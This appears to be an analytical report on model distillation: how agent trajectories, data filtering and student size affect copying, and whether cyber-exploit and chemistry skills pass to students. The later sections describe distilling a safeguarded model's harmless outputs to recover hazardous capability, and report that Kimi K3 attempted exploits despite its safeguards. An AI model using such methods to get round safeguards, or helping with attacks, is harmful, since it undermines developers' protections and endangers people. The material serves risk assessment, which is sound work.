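Programming trajectories contain much that finished code does not. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, give the example of an agent repairing a program after a library update. The agent runs the tests, traces the failure to a function the library no longer offers, and replaces that function everywhere. One test now passes, but the full set exposes a new fault. The agent undoes the change, adds a small wrapper around the new function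 instead, and tests again. Someone who saw only the final code would learn the fix but not how the agent recovered from its mistake.

Programs also come with tests, so developers can sort trajectories automatically. In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 102,582 past changes to public code and kept the 2,308 that fixed at least one failing test without breaking others. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini work on tasks built from those changes, then trained student models on 3,700 successful trajectories, including some in which a test had failed before the final repair.

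Models can improve at agent tasks from a small number of examples. In *FACET* (2026), fine-tuning on only 1,200 successful trajectories raised Qwen3.5-27B from 40.8% to 47.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks with automatic checks. A model from the same family with about 15 times as many parameters scored 49.1%.

In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a larger gain of 11.9 points from the same student on the same benchmark, using about 32,000 verified examples. They rebuilt the agents' workspaces from commands and file contents recorded in trajectories that others had published, which gave them 37,300 environments. They set new tasks in these environments, had Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max solve them, and kept only solutions that passed every test. Training on the new solutions worked far better than imitating the published trajectories. Trajectories can therefore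 be used to build training environments as well as serve as examples to imitate, and a developer could later use those environments for reinforcement learning.

Qwen3.7-Max and its student come from the same company, so the experiment doesn't show how much a developer could gain from a rival's model. Results are mixed when the teacher is a closed model from another company. The best result is in security work. *CyberForge* (2026) reports that a student based on Google's Gemma 4 gained 14.7 points from GPT-5.4-mini's trajectories and came within 1.3 points of its teacher.

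In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had much less success with a stronger closed teacher. They gave four teachers the same command-line tasks, took 8,100 that all four had solved, and trained identical students on each teacher's trajectories. Scores in the table are percentages on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per task | Student, 8 billion | Student, 32 billion |
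|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

Training on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions worked best and training on Claude's worked worst, even though Claude was the best at the tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the worst. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how many of its steps each model shows. DeepSeek-V3.2 often lists a directory before changing it, reads a file before editing it and checks the result afterwards, while Claude tends to make a short series of edits right away. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because when DeepSeek-V3.2 solved the same task several times, training on its longest solutions worked slightly worse than training on its shortest.

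### Three conditions for easy copying

These results suggest that a skill should copy easily when the whole skill is visible in the text, someone can check which examples succeed and remove the bad ones, and the student's base model already has most of the required knowledge. The evidence is good for visibility, fairly good for prior knowledge and surprisingly weak for checking.

Claude's efficient solutions made poor lessons because they left less of the work visible. Yang and colleagues tested this idea by not training students to reproduce the turns in which DeepSeek-V3.2 inspected files and directories. The larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, and the smaller one's from 10.5% to 3.8%. Some of that drop comes from having less text to learn from. In a fairer comparison, where the group excluded the same amount each time, the score was 17.2% without the relevant inspections and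 19.1% without random turns. That gap is small but in the expected direction.

In the web studies, students also did better when they learned the teacher's reasoning as well as its actions. Ishmam and Marino's 4-billion-parameter student reached 29.8% when it learned to write the teacher's reasoning, plans and notes along with the actions, but only 9.7% when it learned the actions alone. Lù and Reddy's student lost about eight points without the reasoning.

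Checking a teacher's attempts before training on them seems to help. When Lù and Reddy trained a student on all 2,999 trajectories, good and bad, it scored 37.0%, 4.5 points worse than when they used only the 2,322 that had passed. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), training on a teacher's unfiltered attempts lowered a student's scores on three programming tests, though the cause was probably the mismatch between the teacher's text and what the student normally writes.

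But removing wrong answers did not help in an experiment by Guha and colleagues. They generated twice as many mathematics answers as they needed and compared ways of discarding half. A student trained on answers verified by a GPT model averaged 61.4% on the mathematics tests, while one trained on a randomly chosen half averaged 64.8%. One possible reason is that teachers get hard questions wrong most often, so filtering for correctness also removes the hardest questions, which are the most useful. A long solution with a wrong ending may also contain many good steps.

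Agents can also learn from failed attempts. *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) describes a training set that deliberately includes them because they show how an agent diagnoses errors. Yang and colleagues trained a larger and a smaller student only on 2,500 of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures. The larger student scored 16.1%, slightly more than it did when trained on 8,100 of Claude's successes. The smaller one scored only 3.5%, so a student may need to be fairly capable to learn from failures.

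An example that passes its test also isn't necessarily useful for training. In *AutoMaster* (2026), training a 9-billion-parameter student on a teacher's ordinary successful trajectories raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 25.5% to 26.6%. With the same teacher and the same number of examples, a better way of producing and selecting the demonstrations raised it to 35.6%. A developer who can't check a teacher's answers is therefore less disadvantaged than the condition implies, at least when the teacher is usually right. Checks still help in choosing tasks, and reinforcement learning depends on them.

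The evidence suggests that students rely on knowledge they had before learning from the teacher. DeepSeek pre-trained the base model beneath DeepSeek-R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,700 times as many as it used to train the students, whose training text was too small to hold much of what the teacher knows. Reinforcement learning also brought a Qwen2.5 base model to 47% on AIME with no teacher to supply new mathematics. And as students get smaller, their scores fall more on GPQA, which requires scientific facts, than on MATH.

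In *FACET*, a student model's final score depended heavily on the model it started from. The same kind of training added 7.1 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters, 8.2 for one with 9 billion and 6.8 for one with 27 billion. The models finished at 24.7%, 35.6% and 47.6%, about as far apart as they began, so copying did not make the small ones substitutes for the large one.

However, it is hard to tell in advance what knowledge a base model contains. The 4-billion-parameter web agent that rose from 1.0% to 41.1% after training must have started with more relevant knowledge than its first score suggested. It also beat a 9-billion-parameter student, which reached only 34.6%. On GPQA, the student trained on OpenThoughts 3 rose from 24.6%, no better than guessing, to 53.7%. Perhaps it already had the scientific knowledge and lacked only the ability to reason with it, but some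 of its training questions came from organic chemistry textbooks, so it may have picked up facts as well. A student tends to need the relevant knowledge before training, but these experiments don't show how much new knowledge a larger dataset would add.

A capable student also needs a capable teacher. In *Tmax* (2026), adding demonstrations from earlier projects helped Qwen3 8B but made the newer Qwen3.5 9B worse, probably because some of the teachers, including DeepSeek-V3.2, were too weak for it. Yet DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best of the four teachers for the older Qwen3 models. A dataset can therefore go out of date within one generation of base models, and a developer who relies on copying has to keep finding stronger teachers.

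## Skills that resist copying

Copying works less well for factual knowledge and long tasks, and when the student model is very small or already good at the task. Researchers first documented some of these problems in 2023, when models trained on ChatGPT's answers looked much better than they were.

### Learning to sound like ChatGPT

After Alpaca, several groups trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that their models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by fine-tuning models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated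 around 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal or better.

On tests with right and wrong answers, however, adding more of ChatGPT's conversations did not improve the student models' factual recall, programming or problem solving, and sometimes made them worse. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before training and 15% after it, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. Some of that drop may have come from the model learning to write long, chatty answers to questions that call for a name or a date. When the researchers trained the same model on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, its score rose to 27%.

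The student models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, the model wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and after training it did so in 81%. The share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. In one example, the student explained a reinforcement learning method with an overview, a neat list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the explanation was completely wrong. A crowd worker without expertise in the subject could easily miss the error. Style is easier to learn because the same phrasing and layout recur in thousands of training examples, while a particular fact may appear only once.

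Gudibande and colleagues concluded that closing the gap to ChatGPT would take "an unwieldy amount of imitation data" or better base models. Developers have since obtained both. DeepSeek started with stronger base models and trained them on about 4 billion tokens, roughly 27 times the most used in the 2023 study, and much of that text was worked reasoning. The resulting models' large gains in mathematics and science overturn the study's finding that imitation does little for problem solving, but not its explanation for that finding.

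Their warning about style still applies. GPT-4, used as a judge, showed the same preferences as the crowd workers, so the chat scores GPT-4o gave students trained with GAD and SODA may partly reflect how much they sound like the teacher. Even style doesn't transfer perfectly. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026), a judge model tried to pick which of two answers came from the teacher. It beat guessing by 15.8 percentage points before the student's training and by 8.1 points afterwards. The remaining differences were mainly in formatting, technical questions and deliberately altered prompts.

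### Why facts need a large student

A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but it has to store facts such as when an obscure museum opened. Earlier research estimates that models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score.

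Newer models are barely better at recalling facts than older ones of the same size. Li estimates a gain of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the science test GPQA, by contrast, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month. Developers have become much better at making small models reason, but they apparently haven't found a way to fit more facts into them.

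DeepSeek-R1 stores facts across all 671 billion of its parameters, even though it uses few of them at a time. Li found that for models of this design, total size predicts recall better than the number of parameters in use. By total size, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student is much smaller than its teacher, R1. On Li's fitted line, a model with 32 billion parameters would score about 21 points below one with 671 billion.

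Coverage matters as well as size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of publications and others fewer than 50. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the accuracy of the references roughly followed

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted α, β and γ to the data. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation. One possible reason is that facts stored in the same network interfere with each other. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal and a larger network reduces the interference, although the data don't prove this account.

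To learn a fact, a student model needs text that states it, preferably several times. A developer who buys answers from a teacher model has to know what to ask, and the teacher may not be much help with that. When Li had GPT-5 write factual questions at set levels of difficulty, about 82% fell into the two easiest levels regardless of the instructions, and a model with only 7 billion parameters could answer questions at those levels. Li therefore took the harder questions from outside databases. A developer who lets the teacher choose the questions will probably get mostly common knowledge.

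Small commercial models show the same weakness. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it describes as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge. In Li's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 47.1% and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.1%. Haiku 4.5 also scored below its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Haiku (54.3%), but that drop may not reflect lost knowledge, because Li counts "I don't know" as a miss and newer models decline to answer more often.

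The training method also affects whether facts transfer. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested this with made-up operations whose results a model had to recall. After on-policy distillation from a teacher that knew new results, a 4-billion-parameter student followed the step-by-step format perfectly but got most of the individual results wrong. It got them right when it trained with the divergence that plain copying minimises. This is probably because the student almost never writes a fact it doesn't know, so the teacher almost never scores one. A customer who can buy only the teacher's text can therefore already use the better method for transferring facts.

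However, relying too heavily on a teacher can weaken factual recall. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found that training more heavily on a teacher's probabilities consistently shifted performance towards reasoning. Students with extensive pre-training recalled fewer facts than they would have after ordinary text prediction. The loss may be temporary, because standard post-training narrowed or reversed it for students of larger teachers, while the reasoning gains remained.

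Student models can also copy a teacher's confidence without acquiring its knowledge. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined students that distillation had made worse and found that they often invented answers to factual questions instead of showing uncertainty. Reasoning for longer didn't recover the missing facts. Gudibande and colleagues had warned in 2023 that training a model to state facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess.

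### How small a student can be

Very small student models can struggle to learn from long reasoning traces. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One teacher wrote long solutions with a lot of checking and backtracking, and the other wrote short ones. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for students from the Qwen2.5 family.

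| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Teacher size had a similar effect. The 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 20.4 after learning from a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 16.9 after learning from a 72-billion-parameter teacher. The 32-billion-parameter student did better with the larger teacher, scoring 59.5 compared with 53.0.

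These results don't set a firm minimum size for student models. Training on one long solution for every four short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone. Small models that specialised in mathematics also had much less trouble with long solutions than general models of the same size, so missing background knowledge may explain part of the problem. More data probably helps too. DeepSeek's smallest student, trained on about a hundred times as many examples, did well on MATH but much less well on AIME.

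### Long tasks and unfamiliar situations

A student model that copies a teacher's successful runs is trained only on situations the teacher reached. If the student makes a mistake, it may reach a web page or a broken program unlike anything in its training, and it is then more likely to make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound on the damage, which comes from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the student departs from the teacher's choice with probability ε in the situations the teacher visits. If J is the expected total cost, then

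J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

The number of extra errors can grow with the square of the task's length because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake and more steps left to ruin after it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) illustrates the worst case with a learner that fails at every step after its first mistake. The table applies this to a student that is 99% reliable at each step and compares it with one that recovers immediately.

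| Steps in the task | Chance of no mistakes | Average steps lost without recovery | Average steps lost with immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 | 1 |
| 200 | 13% | 114 | 2 |

For the 100-step task, the bound T²ε equals 100, so it doesn't rule out losing all 100 steps. A student that can't recover from mistakes would lose about 5 steps if it were 99.9% reliable at each step, compared with 37 at 99%.

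Ross and colleagues proposed training the student on its own path, a method they called DAgger. The student attempts the task, and the expert states what it would have done in each situation the student reached. The developer adds those corrections to the training data, retrains the student and repeats the process. If ε now measures the student's errors on its own path, the bound becomes

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε

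where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Clicking the wrong link usually gives a small u, since the expert can just go back. Deleting the only copy of a file could make u as large as the rest of the task, and then the corrections don't improve the bound.

This is the idea behind on-policy distillation, but it doesn't require the teacher's probabilities. A customer can show the teacher the student's history and ask for the right next action in words. Ishmam and Marino's corrections of failed web tasks worked much this way. But the developer must keep querying the teacher as the student's mistakes change.

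Later theory is more optimistic about plain copying. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with the task's length when the student is trained with log loss, as language models are. Their result assumes that the student can represent the teacher's behaviour, that it uses the same parameters at every step, and that the task's total reward is limited, as in a pass-or-fail task. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so the error per step can fall. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the student relatively worse.

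The assumption that the student can represent the teacher is doubtful when the student is much smaller. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) give distillation into a weaker student as an example where it may fail. They prove that when it does, any training objective that adds up errors token by token can amplify the unavoidable mismatch roughly in proportion to the length of the text. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this, but extracting it may take an impractical amount of computation. Being small therefore probably hurts a student more on longer tasks.

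The results for web agents fit this theory but don't confirm it. Lù and Reddy's student closed much less of the gap to its teacher on long business tasks than on short tasks, but the business tasks also used unfamiliar software, so length may not be the only cause. Luo and colleagues point out that some of an agent's ability also lies outside the model, in its saved memories, its tools and the software that runs it. Training a student on the agent's trajectories doesn't reproduce those parts.

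### Students that are already capable

A model that is already good at a skill can get worse when it is trained to copy another model. *SWE-OPD*, from researchers at Baidu and two Hong Kong universities, started with Qwen3.5-9B, which was already good at programming, and trained it on about 5,000 programming tasks with help from the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers then measured the percentage of real software issues the smaller model could fix on three versions of the SWE-bench test.

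| Training | Verified | Pro | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 35.9 | 43.0 |
| Copying the teacher's unfiltered attempts | 54.8 | 34.5 | 40.5 |
| On-policy, teacher scores the student's likeliest tokens | 60.5 | 39.4 | 45.8 |
| On-policy, teacher scores only the token written | 61.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 |

The researchers think copying pulled the student away from habits that already worked, while on-policy distillation adjusted what it was already doing. But they kept the teacher's failed and unfinished attempts in the copied data because the on-policy runs also kept failures. They acknowledge that copying only successful attempts would probably recover part of the loss, so their experiment doesn't show that on-policy distillation beats the kind of copying a careful developer would do.

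In *FACET*, a student of the same size improved by copying only successful trajectories. The SWE-OPD result is therefore better evidence against careless copying than against copying to a capable student.

On-policy distillation can also fail. When the researchers trained a larger student, GLM-4.5-Air, with the method that scores the most likely tokens, it began repeating itself severely even as its training loss fell. Scoring only the token the student wrote avoided the repetition.

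Both versions need the teacher's log probabilities, so closed models can't be teachers, but the other practical barriers are getting lower. In a faster version, the teacher scores a fixed set of the student's attempts once, which cut computing time by 59% to 73% and still improved the students. It also worked when the teacher and student divided text into different tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the teacher, GLM-4.5-Air rose from 35.8% to 39.7% on the Pro test. A developer can therefore use these methods with an open-weight teacher from another company.

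### Which obstacles more data can remove

A student model can't store more facts than its parameters allow, however good its training text is, and it can't learn an arbitrary fact from text that never states or implies it. A developer can start from a larger base model, but then has to pay to run it or, if no suitable open-weight model exists, to pre-train one. A search tool makes poor recall less of a handicap by letting the student look up published facts, but it doesn't help with facts that a teacher model has stored and the student can't find elsewhere.

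Only part of the difficulty of copying skill at long tasks is unavoidable, because no training method can guarantee recovery from a mistake that can't be undone. If recovery is possible, the student model can learn it from corrections to its own attempts, and a larger student reduces the mismatch with its teacher that accumulates over a long task.

More data and better methods can help much more with weak reasoning in small students, the copying of style without substance, and damage to capable students. Mixing long and short solutions takes little effort, as does discarding failed attempts when a task has an automatic test. Corrections are harder to get because they require repeated access to the teacher. Reinforcement learning also lets a student practise recovering from its own mistakes, and it doesn't need a teacher. Epoch AI expects developers with less computing power to need reinforcement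 learning and its training environments anyway, because copying alone is unlikely to produce good reasoning across many kinds of task.

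## Whether dangerous skills pass to the student

Training on a teacher model's outputs can make a student model better at programming, using websites and solving mathematics problems. It is harder to tell whether it also makes the student better at attacking computers or helping to build weapons, because the teachers most worth copying usually refuse to help with either. A developer who sends one of these teachers a million prompts gets many repaired programs but very few working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw).

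One view, called here the missing-data argument, is that these refusals leave a gap in the student's training data and therefore in its abilities. If the data contains no exploits, it doesn't directly train the student to write them.

The opposing view is that dangerous skill is mostly ordinary skill applied to a harmful end. An attacker reads unfamiliar code, guesses where it will fail, runs a test, studies the error and tries again. A teacher model goes through the same steps when it repairs a bug, which it doesn't refuse to do. If this view is right, a student model can learn most of what an attacker needs from text that no safeguard would block.

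Both arguments can be partly right, since breaking into a modern browser takes general debugging ability and also some techniques that rarely come up in ordinary programming. The disagreement is over how much each contributes. Security skill does seem to transfer when a teacher provides examples of it, since CyberForge's student came within 1.3 points of its teacher after training on security trajectories. The more relevant question here is how much a student gains when the teacher withholds those examples.

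### Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks

The best-known evidence for the missing-data argument comes from Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. A week later two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks.

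The testers used two main tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model earns credit for each milestone it reaches, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker likes on the target (arbitrary code execution). The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish the attack.

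| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 fully exploited none of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models fully exploited nearly half. If Kimi K3 had even a 7% chance of fully exploiting each flaw, it would have failed on all 41 only about one time in twenty.

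The agencies call these results preliminary, and they ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The simulated network had no active defenders, didn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a deliberately built route to the goal. The agencies also switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the table implies.

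Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. That fits the worry that students lose their teachers' safeguards, but it doesn't show that copying was responsible, since Moonshot may have chosen not to train the model to refuse.

### Did blocked outputs cause the shortfall?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. White House official Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Fable, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a dataset of its models' answers would contain a lot of programming but very little exploit development. A student trained on it could match its teacher on general tests and still fail at developing exploits.

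The explanation fits the results, but the article also uses the cyber results to support the accusation of copying. The same results can't strongly support both. If nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's training text came from Claude models, the shortfall is evidence of copying only to the extent that other causes are unlikely, and several are quite likely.

Ordinary delay explains much of Kimi K3's weakness on cyber tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models match closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. A model released in mid-July 2026 should therefore perform like a closed model released between mid-December and mid-March. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing. Kimi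 K3 would have looked weak next to models released after those jumps even if its training data had no particular gap. But delay alone doesn't explain why Kimi K3 did so much better on general tests than on cyber ones, which is the contrast The Decoder set out to explain.

The network attack supports the missing-data argument less than ExploitBench does. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. A model that entirely lacked a necessary skill would have got stuck at the same place every time, so Kimi K3 must have had every skill needed for the route it took, at least some of the time. UK AISI reports that two leading models finished more often: a later version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, Kimi K3's result is not clearly different from GPT-5.5's.

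Two models could know the same techniques and get very different results, because small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model had one chance at each, a model that got past each step 93% of the time would finish about one time in ten, and one that got past each step 98.7% of the time would finish about two times in three. This calculation is simplified. Real agents can retry, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the steps take different amounts of work and that later ones need more specialist knowledge.

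A second evaluation suggests the same thing. The security firm Irregular ran Kimi K3 on its own equipment and gave it three sets of tests, reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model did well on short technical tasks, including some browser exploitation. It was also the first open-weight model to complete any of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly evaluated model could do at the end of 2025. It made progress on open-ended research into real software but produced no confirmed result. Irregular concluded that K3 trails the leading closed models less in basic security knowledge than in staying reliable and efficient over a long operation. A gap in the training data should show up more as missing knowledge, though a model may need to see some long attacks to learn how to run one.

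The shortfall might also exist because Moonshot used less computing power than its American rivals to train Kimi K3, particularly for reinforcement learning, where a model can practise long tasks. Small size holds back many student models, but it seems unlikely to be the main problem for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token.

Deliberate filtering would produce the same pattern as a teacher model that refuses requests. If Moonshot had removed security material from Kimi K3's training data, the model would be good at programming and bad at exploits whichever model taught it. But the filtering Moonshot has described was for the next model, which provides much better evidence on whether dangerous skills pass to the student.

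### Removing the cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power used for post-training, mostly for reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The company found that the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rose steadily as this training increased. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

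Moonshot then removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It compared the filtered model with a version trained on all the material, using its own test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for the earlier Kimi K3 and for an open model from DeepSeek.

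| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material removed (the released model) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |

The model improved by 57 points with the security material and by 48 without it, so more than four fifths of the improvement remained after filtering. If exploit skill came mainly from security examples, removing them should have reduced the improvement by far more than 9.5 points.

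The 9.5-point drop is uncertain, though, because the test may have had only 21 tasks. All four scores are exactly what a test of that size would produce, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks solved. If so, the model solved only two fewer tasks with the filter, a difference too small to separate a modest effect from chance, and the true effect could be close to zero or well above 10 points. The improvement over Kimi K3 is much more certain, since it would be ten tasks even with the filter.

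The scores don't mean that Kimi K3.1 Pro has caught up with the US models in the government test, either. Moonshot's tasks appear to be much easier than ExploitBench's. Both tests count arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 achieved on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of the 41 V8 flaws. Moonshot itself ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

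Maier slightly overstates the result in concluding that offensive ability emerges from broad coding data without anyone training for it, because the unfiltered version had security exercises in its reinforcement learning. The filtered version is better evidence, though the filter did not cover everything. Both versions started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks and whose pre-training probably included many public pages about security. The comparison therefore tests whether general programming practice can build on a model's existing security knowledge. It can't show what would happen to a model trained without any text about security.

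Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base model as Kimi K3, so pre-training compute can't explain why Kimi K3 scored only 33%. More post-training raised the score to 81%, even after Moonshot removed the security material. Too little reinforcement learning therefore looks like the most likely cause of the original weakness, and the teacher model's refusals look less important. This isn't certain, because Moonshot doesn't say whether the new post-training data included text from other companies' models.

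The general-skill argument also weakens the case for blaming distillation. If general programming practice produces exploit ability, a teacher's refusals can't keep that ability from a student, but a developer with enough computing power can also get it without a teacher. Distillation would then matter as a cheaper start on programming, and much of the dangerous ability would come from reinforcement learning.

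Other open-weight models improved at about the same time, and the limits on full exploits seen in July did not last long. By its developer's figures, reported in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in August, roughly a month after Kimi K3 scored 32%. Separately, Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

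### What harmless answers carried in chemistry

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues trained open models on a safeguarded model's harmless answers, which closed about 40% of the gap between the open models and an unrestricted leading model in a hazardous chemistry domain (*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, 2026). None of the Kimi results comes from an experiment like this, in which a known student learned from a known teacher with its safeguards on.

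This is the most direct support for the general-skill argument, but about 60% of the gap remained, either because the safeguards were still blocking something useful or because the students were too weak to use what they got. It's also unclear whether the recovered 40% came from new chemistry in the harmless answers or from the students getting better at using chemistry they had learned in pre-training. The model becomes more capable either way, which may be all that matters for misuse, but the explanation affects how far the result generalises. If the training mostly brought out existing knowledge, a base model that had never learned the chemistry would gain much less.

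The chemistry result complements the Kimi evidence. Exploit skill might pass easily through ordinary programming only because the two activities are so alike and a computer can check both. Neither is true to the same degree in chemistry, where an answer can't be tested by running it, but the result suggests that harmless text can still pass on some dangerous skill.

### How far open models trail on cyber

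If dangerous skills do reach following developers, we also need to know how long they take to arrive. UK AISI has made the most careful public measurement of this delay for cyber skills, estimating it at 4 to 7 months. The institute ran open-weight and closed models through the same tests, paired each open model with the closed model whose results it matched, and counted the months between their release dates.

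Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. UK AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 of its tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per task, and the matches between open and closed models stayed the same.

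The institute also tested the models on "The Last Ones" and other simulated networks, where it let each model use up to 100 million tokens per run and averaged the results of ten runs.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks: closest closed model | Lag | Network attack: closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
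| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. It seems to have narrowed since then, although the 2026 figure is based on two models. The headline range also slightly understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags. On the network attack, the model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't among the best at cyber tasks when it came out.

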